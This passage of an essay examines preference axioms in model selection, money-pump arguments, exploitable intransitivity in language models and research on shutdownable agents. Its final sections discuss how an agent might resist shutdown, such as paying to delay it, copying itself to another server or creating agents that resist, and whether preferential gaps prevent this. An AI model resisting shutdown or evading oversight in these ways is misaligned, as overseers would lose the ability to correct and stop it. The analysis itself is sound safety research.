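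Muandet also cites experiments as support. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz reported in 2021 that specialised methods for learning from several environments did no better than ordinary empirical risk minimisation when they tuned everything carefully. But their ordinary method pooled the data from all the training environments, so it minimised an average of their risks, which is one of the rules the theorem excludes. Its success suggests that averaging often works well, and it does not support learning from one environment.

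### Giving up one of the conditions

Few designers would give up Pareto optimality, since that could mean selecting a model that is worse everywhere. The other conditions are more negotiable.

**Independence.** Engineers who compare models on several benchmarks often rescale each benchmark so that the best model scores 0 and the worst scores 1, and then average. This removes the problem of units. Adding h, with risks of 0 and 9, gives rescaled averages of about 0.46 for f and 0.50 for g, so f ranks above g. If h's second risk were 5, the averages would be 0.75 and 0.50, and g would rank above f even though neither f nor g has changed. If the engineer always rescales with the same set of models, the selections are internally consistent, but the choice between two models depends on the results of a third.

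The theorem requires a rule that can handle any combination of risks, but real environments may produce only some combinations. Suppose an engineer trains three hypotheses, one with a light penalty on complexity, one with a medium penalty and one with a heavy penalty.

| Penalty | Risk at hospital 1 | Risk at hospital 2 | Risk at hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 2 |
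| Heavy | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Each hospital has one best level of penalty, and its risk rises as the penalty moves away from that level. A majority of hospitals prefers medium to light, medium to heavy and light to heavy, so there is no cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences never form a cycle when an odd number of voters have preferences of this shape without ties. In such cases, majority voting meets all four conditions.

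Muandet regards many standard assumptions in machine learning as restrictions of this kind, including the assumption that some relationship in the data stays the same in every environment. But engineers usually can't test whether the restriction holds in an environment they have not seen.

This way out also weakens Muandet's claim that neither more data nor larger models alone can escape the impossibility. The theorem holds for infinite classes of hypotheses, but it concerns how a rule behaves across all possible risks and doesn't imply that the risks an engineer actually faces will conflict. If a large model receives the name of the hospital as an input, the class may contain a hypothesis that matches the best available predictor at each hospital. That hypothesis has the lowest risk at each of these hospitals, so no trade-off is needed, although the problem returns when a patient comes from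 a new hospital.

**Internal consistency.** Muandet warns that giving up internal consistency makes model selection extremely hard, but an algorithm can keep part of it by selecting every hypothesis that no other hypothesis in the class beats in all environments. This rule meets the four conditions, since it uses only the order of the risks and no single environment determines every choice. It also satisfies alpha, because removing hypotheses can't cause a remaining one to be beaten. It violates only beta, for the same reason as the cautious flat-finder that returned every unbeaten flat.

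The drawback is indecision, because every environment can now veto a preference. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if only strict preferences have to be transitive, Arrow's other conditions imply that some group of voters is decisive together and that each member can veto the others' preferences. If the risks of two hypotheses were unrelated across environments, one of them would beat the other in every environment with probability 1/2 for two environments and 1/512 for ten. Real risks are usually correlated, which makes agreement more likely, but a federated system with thousands of participants could still end up selecting almost every hypothesis it considered.

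### Leaving the choice to the user

Muandet's later work allows preferences to be incomplete during training and relies on the user to complete them. In the main example in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024), an engineer trains a diagnostic model on data from hospitals across Europe without knowing where doctors will use it. A cautious doctor might want the model that does best in the worst case, while one who knows the local conditions might want the model that does best on average. An engineer who minimises either worst-case or average error has a complete and transitive ranking of the possible models, but has made the doctor's decision without knowing what the doctor knows.

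An *imprecise learner* instead keeps a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that might describe the place of use. It weakly prefers f to g only if f's expected loss is no higher than g's under every distribution in the set. If the set contains all mixtures of the training hospitals, this requires f to be at least as good as g at each hospital. The earlier f, with risks of 2 and 5, and g, with risks of 4 and 2, are then incomparable.

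To make this usable, Singh and colleagues train one model that takes a number λ between 0 and 1 as an extra input. The user sets λ after training, and the model should behave as if the engineer had trained it to minimise the average risk over the worst 1 − λ fraction of environments. This average is called the *conditional value at risk*, a term from finance. For example, suppose there are two hypotheses, p and q, and four hospitals, where p has risks of 1, 1, 2 and 8 and q has a risk of 4 at each.

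| Setting of λ | What counts | Risk of p | Risk of q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all four hospitals | 3 | 4 | p |
| 0.25 | worst three | 3.67 | 4 | p |
| 0.5 | worst two | 5 | 4 | q |
| close to 1 | worst one | 8 | 4 | q |

A single network may not be able to reach the optimum for every λ at once. Singh and colleagues object to handling this by averaging the objective uniformly over all values of λ, because a uniform average is itself a definite judgement about which settings matter. Their training procedure instead computes the direction of improvement for several settings and combines these directions using the weights that make the combined step shortest. They prove that a small enough step in that direction improves the result for at least one setting and worsens it for none. The weights change during training and depend on the state of the model, not on a guess about the user.

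They measured success by the largest shortfall, over all λ, from a model trained specifically for that λ. In a simulation with 250 training environments, the relation between input and output sloped upwards in about half of them and downwards in the rest. The imprecise learner's largest shortfall was 0.87, compared with 2.01 for a model trained for the worst case and 6.18 for one trained for the average. They also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, treating each season of two years as an environment. The corresponding shortfalls were 0.42, 0.66 and 4.81, and averaging uniformly over λ gave 0.72. The model trained for the average had the largest shortfalls because it served cautious users badly. Assuming that every user was cautious would have led to a much smaller shortfall, at least on the bicycle data.

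This approach does not solve the problem of comparability, because finding the worst hospitals still requires a common scale for their risks. If one hospital switched from measuring in days to measuring in hours, it might become the worst at every level of caution. The user chooses how cautious to be, but not how errors at one hospital convert into errors at another.

The user also cannot indicate which training hospitals resemble their own, because λ treats all of them alike. Singh and colleagues considered letting users weight the environments freely, but decided against it because the weights would be hard to interpret and users might favour the environments that are easiest to predict. This protects careless users, but a doctor who knows that the local patients are much like those in Lyon has useful information that the model cannot take into account.

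In *Imprecise Generalisation*, Muandet (2025) presents the division of labour as a general principle, in which the learner deals with the limits of the data and the operator decides which conditions the model should be good for. Muandet suggests that the same separation exists for language models, which one organisation may train and another adapt. But the division works only if users know their own λ. Singh and colleagues assume that they do, though they acknowledge that eliciting these preferences is a challenge. A doctor who has never had to choose between average and worst-case performance may find the two models as hard to compare as the engineer did.

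## Whether cyclic preferences can be exploited

Muandet defends internal consistency mainly because it makes model selection easier. Philosophers and economists more often defend transitivity with the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean lets a newly hired professor swap one contract for another for $20 each time. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

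A letting agency could do the same to the flat-finder that ignores differences smaller than 30 euros, 3 square metres or 3 minutes. Suppose the flat-finder can sign leases for a tenant who lives in flat A at 900 euros a month. The agency offers three moves and adds one euro to the monthly rent each time.

| Current flat | Offer | Why the system accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A at 900 | C at 921 | The commute is 4 minutes shorter, and 21 euros is too little to count |
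| C at 921 | B at 942 | B is 4 square metres larger, and 21 euros is too little to count |
| B at 942 | A at 903 | A is 39 euros cheaper |

The tenant is back in A and pays three euros a month more. The next round works the same way, because the surcharge has raised every rent equally. After ten rounds the rent is 930 euros. If anyone now offered A at 900, the system would detect the difference, but the agency has no reason to make that offer.

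This pump depends on four assumptions about the agent:

- Its preferences are strict. An agent that merely ties A with C has no reason to pay for the move.
- They are stable. An agent that stopped preferring A to B after its second move would stay in B.
- Each is strong enough to survive a fee. The flat-finder would pay anything under ten euros a move.
- It judges each offer as if no others would follow.

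*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* attacks the third assumption by pointing out that there may be no payment small enough to be acceptable, nor any lottery with a small enough chance of paying a dollar. This is right in principle, but a trader could easily find a small enough payment in a shopping system that deals in cents. On stability, Gustafsson replies that an agent that must abandon its cycle to avoid losing money has conceded the argument. The fourth assumption causes the most trouble.

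### An agent that sees the offers coming

Anybody can lose money to a better-informed trader, so a loss shows that an agent's preferences are irrational only if the agent knew what was coming. Wlodek Rabinowicz likewise describes the exploiter in such arguments as someone who knows no more than the agent does.

An agent that knows all three offers can reason backwards from the last one (*backward induction*). The flat-finder can predict that if it moves to B, it will then move to A at 903. Moving from C at 921 to B would therefore lead to A at 903, and it prefers C. So it will move to C and refuse the second offer. It will have paid one euro for a flat it prefers to the original, which is not exploitation.

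Defenders of the argument have answered by redesigning the pump. In the versions below, only a return to A costs anything, namely one euro.

In Rabinowicz's 2000 version, the trader repeats any offer that the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. The offers are C for A, B for C, and A at 901 for B. The agent will accept the last offer whatever it holds at that point.

1. If it took the first offer and now holds C, accepting B leads to A at 901, and refusing leads to B. It prefers A at 901, so it accepts.
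2. If it refused the first offer and still holds A, accepting C leads to B, and refusing leads to C. It prefers B, so it accepts.
3. The first offer is therefore a choice between A at 901 and B. The agent accepts and ends up with A at 901, although it could have kept A at 900.

The weak point is the second step, which concerns what the agent would do after refusing an offer it should have accepted. An agent that has just made that mistake may have little reason to expect to reason perfectly afterwards.

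Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoided this problem in 2020 with the *Upfront Money Pump*. The agent holds A and receives up to three offers in a fixed order: A at 901, then B, then C. Accepting any offer ends the process. At the last offer, the agent would take C over A. At the second, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, it is choosing between A at 901 and B, so it takes A and pays the extra euro. Since the process ends there, the argument doesn't need to predict how the agent would reason after making a mistake.

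The fee can grow without limit. If the trader starts with three more offers (A at 902, then B at 941, then C at 921), the same reasoning leads the flat-finder to pay two euros. Gustafsson describes a version in which the agent pays more than a million dollars to keep what it already had.

Oddly, a short-sighted agent does well here. It refuses A at 901, refuses B because it prefers A, and then accepts C without paying. A trader who wants to use the Upfront Money Pump must therefore know how the agent reasons as well as what it prefers.

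Another response to the foresight objection uses chance. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, applies dominance reasoning to a modified pump, and Gustafsson has a version that uses a lottery. Suppose the agent owns a ticket that gives it flat A, B or C with equal probability. After the draw, the trader will offer to exchange whichever flat the agent wins for the one it prefers to that flat, for two euros. The agent will accept in every case, so it will still have an equal chance of each flat but be two euros poorer. Before the draw, the trader offers to cancel the later exchange for one euro. An agent with foresight will pay the euro, and a short-sighted one will refuse and lose two euros later.

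| Version | Short-sighted agent | Agent with foresight | Assumption about sequential choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | pays | does not pay for A | each offer judged alone |
| Repeated offers | pays | pays | backward induction even after mistakes |
| Upfront | gets C free | pays | backward induction only where no mistake has occurred |
| Lottery | pays two euros | pays one euro | backward induction, plus a dominance rule for lotteries |

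### Sticking to a plan

An agent could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*, and it defeats all four versions. The pumps designed to exploit agents with foresight rely on an assumption that rules it out, which is that only the options still open should affect a choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability.

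Gustafsson defends the principle by arguing that following a plan is irrational once the agent prefers to deviate from it. When the last offer arrives, the agent prefers C to A, and its earlier plan to keep A gives it no reason to forgo C. An agent could instead have a standing dislike of being pumped, but Gustafsson thinks it is also irrational to care about this for its own sake, because by then the lost chance to keep A for nothing is a sunk cost.

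These replies are more convincing for people than for machines. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the idea that adopting a plan removes the ability to deviate from it, because people know from the experience of planning that they can still change their minds. But a programmer can write a system that cannot deviate from its plan. Gustafsson also objects that binding oneself is an extra option, which the original problem did not contain and which might be expensive. That objection protects the verdict on cyclic preferences, but a tenant who wants the rent to stay at 900 euros has no reason to care whether the system that refused the offers was ideally rational.

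Some critics object that the argument counts against every agent, even one with transitive preferences. In their example, an agent receives an endless series of offers, each worth one more euro, but must return the money and pay a fine if it accepts them all. An agent with transitive preferences seems bound to accept each offer and so to lose. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight would not accept them all. It may miss some gains, but that is different from paying for something it could have kept. Real systems make only finitely many trades, so this objection matters less for them than resolute choice does.

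### From cycles to full transitivity

The money pumps so far rule out only strict cycles. Full transitivity also rules out a chain of ties whose first and last options aren't tied, which can arise when an agent can't detect small differences. Gustafsson covers these cases by assuming completeness, which needs a separate money pump, and then turning the chain of ties into a strict cycle.

Suppose options u, v and w have losses of 0, 0.8 and 1.6. An agent with the earlier tolerance of 1 ties u with v and v with w but prefers u to w. Three lotteries can offer these options as prizes, with the same three equally likely events determining which prize each lottery gives.

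| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | u | w | v |
| Second | w | v | u |
| Third | v | u | w |

The first lottery is better than the second in one event and ties with it in the other two. The second compares with the third in the same way, as does the third with the first. If the agent must prefer a lottery that is at least as good in every event and better in one, its strict preferences form a cycle, and a trader can exploit it with a money pump.

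But an agent that applied its tolerance to average loss would not have this cycle. Each lottery has an average loss of 0.8, so the agent would rank all three as tied and pay for none of them. It would violate the dominance rule without losing any money. The case against intransitive ties therefore depends more on that rule than on exploitation, and an approximate risk minimiser is in much less danger of being exploited than the flat-finder.

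### From rationality to predictions about machines

Gustafsson's conclusion in *Money-Pump Arguments* is about rationality, not consequences. He treats the likelihood of meeting a money pump as irrelevant, on the grounds that an agent's rationality should not depend on luck, and he explicitly does not aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful. Predicting how artificial agents will behave, or deciding how to build them, requires a further argument.

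In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales examines the argument that an agent avoids exploitation only if it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, meaning the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. On this argument, if we expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, we should also expect it to act this way. Bales concludes that the argument fails. *There are no coherence theorems* makes a related point about the standard theorem, by which preferences that satisfy certain axioms, including completeness and transitivity, fit an expected-utility function. Exploitation is not part of that theorem, so the link has to come from money pumps and their assumptions.

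A more practical version of the argument is that losing money is bad performance, so developers will presumably penalise it in training until the exploitable patterns disappear. This works for patterns that produce losses during training. But 100 flats contain 161,700 groups of three, any of which might form a cycle, and a developer is unlikely to test a money pump on each. Training also penalises the loss rather than the cycle that caused it, so a system could learn to refuse every offer with a surcharge and keep all its cyclic preferences. It would then lose nothing in training but might still lose money to a trader who collected the fee in some other form.

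*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) trains language models against bounded classes of bettors, which makes this limit explicit. Passing such a test shows that those bettors can't exploit the model, but a cleverer bettor still might.

Some evidence suggests that training can remove inconsistencies it does not target. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its probabilities also became harder to exploit on a separate benchmark. But forecasting is a favourable case, because a model that gets closer to the true probabilities of events, which are coherent, tends to become more coherent. Training cannot move a model closer to the true preference between a shorter commute and a larger flat, because no such preference exists. Cycles also survive current training. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language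 model preferences* (2026) found, in every combination of model and dataset it tested, intransitivity that random noise around a single ranking could not explain.

Foresight also matters less here than in the philosophical debate. A shopping system usually doesn't know what a seller will offer next, so the simple pump, which philosophers consider the weakest, may be the most realistic. A trader could also question a public model thousands of times to find a cycle before making any offer, and a system with no memory between sessions would not notice that it had owned the same flat before. Rabinowicz argues that a competent agent is exploitable only if it makes its choices one by one rather than all together. A company that runs many copies of a model, each handling one purchase, has built such an agent, but it can log all the purchases and stop any series that returns to its starting point,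 without changing the model's preferences.

### Money pumps against language models

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, treat the problem as a safety concern because people already use language models for tasks such as automated negotiation. They consider both money pumps and *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens and which exploit incoherent probabilities. According to Andrews, they observe that a trader can construct pumps directly from the intransitive preferences of language models. (The losses in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) come from models' forecasts, so they give no indication of how much a money pump would extract.)

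Their remedy is a separate "rationality layer". For preferences, it counts a model's varying answers as votes and records which option wins each pair. If the majorities form a cycle, the layer searches for a *maximum cut*, roughly the split into an upper and a lower group that best agrees with the majorities. It then splits each group the same way until all the options are ranked.

Suppose a model answers each question about the three flats 100 times. It chooses A over B 70 times, B over C 60 times and C over A 55 times, so the winning margins are 40, 20 and 10. One simple way to score a division is to add the margins of the majorities it matches and subtract the margins of those it reverses. Putting A above the other two scores 40 − 10 = 30, more than any other division. The layer then puts B above C, so the final ranking is A, B, C, which reverses only the narrowest majority.

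A trader can't money-pump a system that always follows this ranking, because a ranking contains no cycles. But the system has to rank all the flats in advance and keep that ranking. If it held a new vote on whichever two flats were on offer, C would beat A by 55 to 45 and the cycle would return. The protection also covers only the flats on the list, and the absence of cycles doesn't make the ranking good for the tenant.

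Chadwick and colleagues mention the philosopher Simon Goldstein's argument that the architecture of language models makes them incapable in principle of having coherent probabilities and transitive preferences. According to this argument, a model that predicts text selects the most likely description of an action, which may not describe the most valuable action. Even if Goldstein is right, his conclusion applies only to the model. A larger system that consults the model once and then follows a stored ranking can have transitive preferences whatever the model's architecture.

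### An algorithm that trades nothing

A learning algorithm that selects one model and stops can't lose money in this way. The closest equivalent is a selection process that never settles, like that of the company that replaced its model whenever a new one won a direct comparison. If each replacement costs one unit for testing and installation, a cycle of three models costs the company three units and returns it to the first model. The loss is the same as in the example of the flats, but nobody collects the money. Keeping the old models in the comparison would again prevent the loss.

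Something similar happens in *self-play*, where a system learns a game by playing against its latest version. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, training can cycle through them indefinitely without improving. When DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II in 2019, it guarded against this by making new versions play against a pool of earlier ones. The cycle comes from the game itself, as in rock, paper, scissors, so comparing two strategies more accurately would not remove it. The engineers instead changed what they measured. A strategy's average result against a fixed pool is a single number, so ranking strategies by it cannot produce a cycle.

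Language models that judge other models can create the same difficulty. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the judges' preferences were not transitive and that the ranking of the models depended on the baseline. A developer who relies on such a judge to choose between versions may keep cycling through the same ones. Capping the number of rounds would limit what the developer spends, but the final choice would be whichever version was in place when the rounds ran out.

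## Whether incomplete preferences are a flaw

An agent can avoid cycles and still be unable to rank some of its options, so completeness needs a separate justification. Robert Aumann, one of the economists who built the standard theory, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Duarte 2026, *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*). He thought all the axioms described real life inaccurately, but he found this one "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning even as an ideal.

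### Why an agent may lack a ranking

One reason is that the agent has several aims and no exchange rate between them. Suppose an engineer is choosing a diagnostic model for two hospitals:

| Model | Risk at hospital 1 | Risk at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 4 |
| f′ | 2 | 5 |
| g | 4 | 1 |

Model f is better than f′ at both hospitals. But to rank f against g, the engineer has to decide how much extra risk at one hospital would cancel out a lower risk at the other. If there is no basis for that decision, any ranking of f and g only reflects a number the engineer made up.

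In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how to describe such an agent mathematically. They kept the usual axioms for preferences over lotteries and dropped completeness. The agent's preferences then correspond to a set of utility functions, all of which have to agree:

f ≽ g exactly when U(f) ≥ U(g) for every U in the set.

In the hospital example, each U could be the negative of a weighted average of the two risks, with its own weight w on hospital 1. If w can be anything from 0 to 1, f and g are incomparable. But if the engineer knows only that hospital 1 matters more than hospital 2, every w is above 0.5, and f's weighted average risk, 4 − 3w, is always below g's, 1 + 3w. Partial knowledge can therefore make some options comparable without producing a complete ranking.

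The other reason is that the agent's beliefs are too vague to rank the options. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes the economist Truman Bewley's model of such an agent. Like the imprecise learner, the agent weakly prefers one option to another only if the first does at least as well under every probability distribution in a set.

A bet pays 10 if a new drug passes its trial and nothing otherwise, and a forecaster can say only that the probability of passing is between 0.4 and 0.7. The bet's expected value is therefore between 4 and 7. The forecaster ranks the bet above a guaranteed 3 and below a guaranteed 8, but can't rank it against a guaranteed 5 or 6.

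Nakamura and Yanagita contrast this with a rule on which the agent weakly prefers f to g if f is at least as good as g under at least *one* distribution. These preferences are complete but can be intransitive. The forecaster would weakly prefer a certain 5 to the bet (at a probability of 0.4) and the bet to a certain 6 (at 0.7), but not a certain 5 to a certain 6. The same vague beliefs therefore lead to incomplete preferences if a comparison must hold under every distribution, and to intransitive preferences if one distribution is enough.

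Nishimura and Ok prove a similar result about their agent, which has one relation for the comparisons it is sure of and another for the choices it makes when pressed. A single set of transitive relations always determines both. The agent is sure that f is at least as good as g if every relation in the set ranks f at least as high as g, and it may choose f over g if at least one of them does.

### Telling a gap from a tie

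An algorithm that cannot rank every pair of models can still return all the *undominated* ones, meaning those that no other model in the class beats at both hospitals.

| Class | Selected |
|---|---|
| {f, f′} | f |
| {f, g} | f, g |
| {f′, g} | f′, g |
| {f, f′, g} | f, g |

Like the cautious flat-finder's choices, these choices satisfy alpha but violate beta, because adding f rules out f′ but not g. If we read the choices as revealing preferences, g ties with both f and f′, although f beats f′. The coffee drinker who can't taste one grain of sugar shows the same pattern, but for a different reason.

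The small-improvement test from the pyramids and panda examples shows that f′ and g are incomparable, not tied. Improving f′ slightly at both hospitals turns it into f, yet the algorithm still has no preference between f and g. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) call the improved option a *sweetening* in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They say that any sweetening turns indifference into a preference, but a *preferential gap* remains after at least some sweetenings or their opposite, *sourings*.

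The coffee drinker's ties also survive a small improvement, so one step is not enough to distinguish a gap in preferences from poor discrimination, though two steps can be. Suppose there is also a model f″ with risks of 3 and 6, and the agent can tell f from f′ and f′ from f″. An agent with a fixed tolerance on a single scale can't tie g with both f and f″, because f and f″ are more than two tolerances apart. An agent that compares models hospital by hospital will leave g unranked against all three. An observer can therefore improve an option by two noticeable steps and see whether the apparent tie survives. This test is less reliable if the agent's tolerance varies from pair to pair.

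### A money pump whose steps are optional

Critics of incomplete preferences also use a money pump. The agent starts with A-plus, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A, a slightly worse version of A-plus. It has no preference between B and either version of A, so its preferences permit both swaps. In the hospital example, the engineer replaces f with g and later replaces g with f′, which is worse than f at both hospitals. Gustafsson uses a pump of this form in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend completeness.

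Unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, which wants each swap in its money pump, the agent here only has no objection to the swaps, and refusing would fit its preferences just as well. That weakens the argument, because the pump shows only that a loss is possible. But an agent that decides at random is still at risk. If it tosses a fair coin at each offer, it ends up with f′ a quarter of the time, and a trader who can repeat a refused offer will almost certainly succeed eventually.

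A simple remedy is never to take an option worse than one already turned down. Elliott Thornley proposed this policy in *There are no coherence theorems*, and Sami Petersen treated it formally in 2023. Giving up an option counts as turning it down, so after swapping f for g, the engineer has to refuse f′, because f′ is worse than f.

In any series of swaps, an agent whose strict preferences are transitive never has to hold an option worse than one it has turned down.

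1. At the start it has turned nothing down, so the claim is true.
2. Suppose the claim is true while the agent holds h, and a trader offers y. If the agent prefers y to h, it accepts. The policy allows this, because if the agent had already turned down some x that it prefers to y, it would also prefer x to h by transitivity, and the claim would have been false.
3. If the agent does not prefer y to h, it can keep h. It has then turned down y, but y is no better than what it holds. It may also accept y, provided that it does not prefer h to y and the policy allows the swap.

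An agent can avoid ever being left with something worse than an option it gave up, whatever series of offers it receives. To do this, it needs transitive strict preferences and a record of what it has turned down, but not foresight or a complete ranking.

Gustafsson would object that the record should not matter, because under Decision-Tree Separability only the options still open count. That objection is serious against resolute choice, which makes an agent with cyclic preferences refuse a swap that it wants. It is weaker here because the engineer has no preference between f′ and g when the offer of f′ arrives, and so can follow the record without acting against any present preference.

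The practical weakness is memory. As with cyclic preferences, copies of a shopping system that each handle one purchase would need a shared log.

### Whether the gaps close anyway

In 2023 John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that an agent that avoids such losses will end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. This is partly true even of the simple policy. Once the engineer has given up f for g and refuses f′, an observer could conclude that the engineer ranks g above f′. As the agent turns down more options, those refusals will determine more of its later choices.

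But the record does not reveal a ranking that existed from the start. Suppose another engineer starts with an improved version of g, with risks of 3 and 0, and gives it up for f′. This engineer must now refuse g and so appears to rank f′ above g. Both engineers started with the same preferences and differ only in their histories.

Wentworth and Lorell's stronger argument concerns plans. They compare the agent's aims to committee members who each have a veto and could all gain by making deals in advance. Suppose the engineer will receive two offers. The first would lower the risk at hospital 1 by 3 and raise the risk at hospital 2 by 1. The second would lower the risk at hospital 2 by 3 and raise the risk at hospital 1 by 1. Each offer alone is a trade-off, so the engineer may refuse both, even though accepting both would lower the risk at each hospital by 2.

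An engineer who compares whole plans will therefore commit to accepting both. If there are many different offers of this kind and the engineer can randomise, then to reach a plan that could not be improved for both hospitals, the engineer must choose as if there were one exchange rate between the two risks, as an agent with complete preferences would.

This is a good reason to expect some gaps to close in an agent that plans far ahead, but it doesn't show which exchange rate the agent should adopt. The two offers are worth accepting together at any rate between 1 to 3 and 3 to 1. If the hospitals ought to settle the rate, an assistant that picks one to make its plans tidy has made their decision for them. The argument also depends on the agent foreseeing the offers and committing to a plan. An agent that deals with offers one at a time may keep its gaps, though it will miss some bargains.

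### Assistants that learn from forced choices

Two groups of researchers go further and argue that incompleteness is useful in AI. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies an assistant that tries to satisfy a person's preferences but must learn them from the person's choices. The assistant has found a new action that might improve on the status quo. It can carry out the action, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then allows or blocks it.

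The first case is a person with a single utility function. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring to them is at least as good for the assistant as the alternatives. If the person does make mistakes and the assistant is certain what they want, deferring is never the best choice, because the person might block a good action or allow a bad one. So an assistant has less reason to accept supervision from someone whose choices look unreliable.

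Forced choices can make a rational person look unreliable. Developers commonly train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better, without letting them say that the two are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person with two conflicting aims decides on the spot how much weight to give each, and that this weight varies from one occasion to the next, so the same person can answer the same question differently.

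Suppose we force somebody to choose repeatedly between the diagnostic models, and the improvised weight on hospital 1 averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The person picks f over g whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is about 84% of the time. They pick f over f′ every time, because f wins at both hospitals whatever the weight. In general, the probability of picking x over y is approximately

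Φ( [ū(x) − ū(y)] / (τ · |d₁ − d₂|) ),

where ū is utility at the average weight, d₁ and d₂ are the advantages of x over y on each aim, τ is the standard deviation of the weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For f and g, the numerator is 0.6 and the denominator is 0.1 × 6, which gives Φ(1), or 84%. For a given τ, the choices become more erratic as the two aims pull harder against each other and the average weight comes closer to balancing them.

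An assistant that assumes a single utility function would treat the other 16% as mistakes. If it were also certain of that function, it would never defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of aligning AI systems is "flawed from the start". They propose letting people report that options are incomparable and having the assistant learn a separate utility function for each aim. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated by another action.

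The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy is weaker than it may seem. If the new action and the status quo are incomparable, acting immediately is also undominated, so an assistant that took any undominated action might still act without asking. Benavoli and colleagues assume that an undecided assistant takes no action, and much of the safety comes from that default.

Forced choices are also less harmful if the assistant models its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations with noisy preferences, an assistant that used a single best estimate never deferred, while assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. A developer who only added a "no preference" button still couldn't tell whether people found two answers equally good or couldn't compare them. Asking people again after improving one of the answers would help distinguish the two cases.

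### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

Thornley and colleagues use incompleteness for a different purpose, which is to keep agents from interfering with their own shutdown. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Several theorems suggest that agents meeting a few seemingly harmless conditions will often have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown. Completeness is one of those conditions, so they propose training agents that violate it.

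A *trajectory* is everything that happens up to the moment of shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley and colleagues call this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". Suppose a coin-collecting agent prefers a long run with two coins to a long run with one, but has no preference between a short run with one coin and either long run. If it were indifferent between the short run and each long run, then by transitivity it would also be indifferent between the two long runs, but it prefers the one with two coins. So it must have a preferential gap.

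Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference between them if it sometimes picks each. An agent that satisfies POST therefore chooses at random between a short run and a long one. This sounds alarming because it suggests that the agent would decide at random whether to obey a shutdown command.

Thornley and colleagues answer that real agents rarely choose outright how long they run before shutdown. They can only make an earlier or later shutdown more or less likely, and they usually have to give something up to do so. An agent with no preference about when it is shut down has no reason to make that sacrifice. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that made it anyway to a person who freely lets a coin decide and then pays to bias it. They call an agent that never makes such sacrifices *neutral*.

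Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give a more precise rule. If two options can lead to the same lengths, the agent adds up each option's expected utility at each length, ignores how likely the lengths are, and chooses the higher total. Suppose an agent can spend part of its effort on delaying shutdown:

| Option | Chance of a long run | Score if short | Score if long | Expected score | Total the agent compares |
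|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Pay to delay it | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 8.2 | 10 |

An ordinary maximiser of expected score would give up some score for a better chance of a long run, because a long run is worth so much more. The neutral agent wouldn't, because that would lower its score whether the run is long or short.

The argument depends on resistance always having some downside for the agent. If copying itself to another server also gave the agent more computing power, resisting might raise its score at every length, and neutrality would not stop it. An updated account of the work by Cullen and colleagues, *Towards shutdownable agents*, includes a related concession in a reply to a reader's question: POST by itself does not guarantee that an agent won't create other agents that resist shutdown. According to the same reply, exact copies would also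 be neutral, and a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing.

Wentworth and Lorell's objection is also more worrying here than in the hospital example. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of two tasks. A short run yields 2 coins in both tasks, while a long run yields 3 coins in the first and 10 in the second. If the agent chooses the run length at random in each task, its long runs yield 6.5 coins on average.

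If it instead always chooses the short run in the first task and the long run in the second, its long runs yield 10, its short runs still yield 2, and the overall chance of a long run is still one half. An agent that planned for both tasks together would have good reason to do this. It would then insist on the long run whenever it faced the second task, as if it were trading off extra time against yield. Thornley's training method treats each task separately, so it doesn't reward such a plan, but a more capable agent might find it.

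### How the training works and how well

To train for POST, Thornley and colleagues have an agent repeat the same task many times without any memory of earlier attempts. They reduce the reward for lengths that the agent has chosen often. The reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a constant below 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, i is the number of the current attempt, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at this length.

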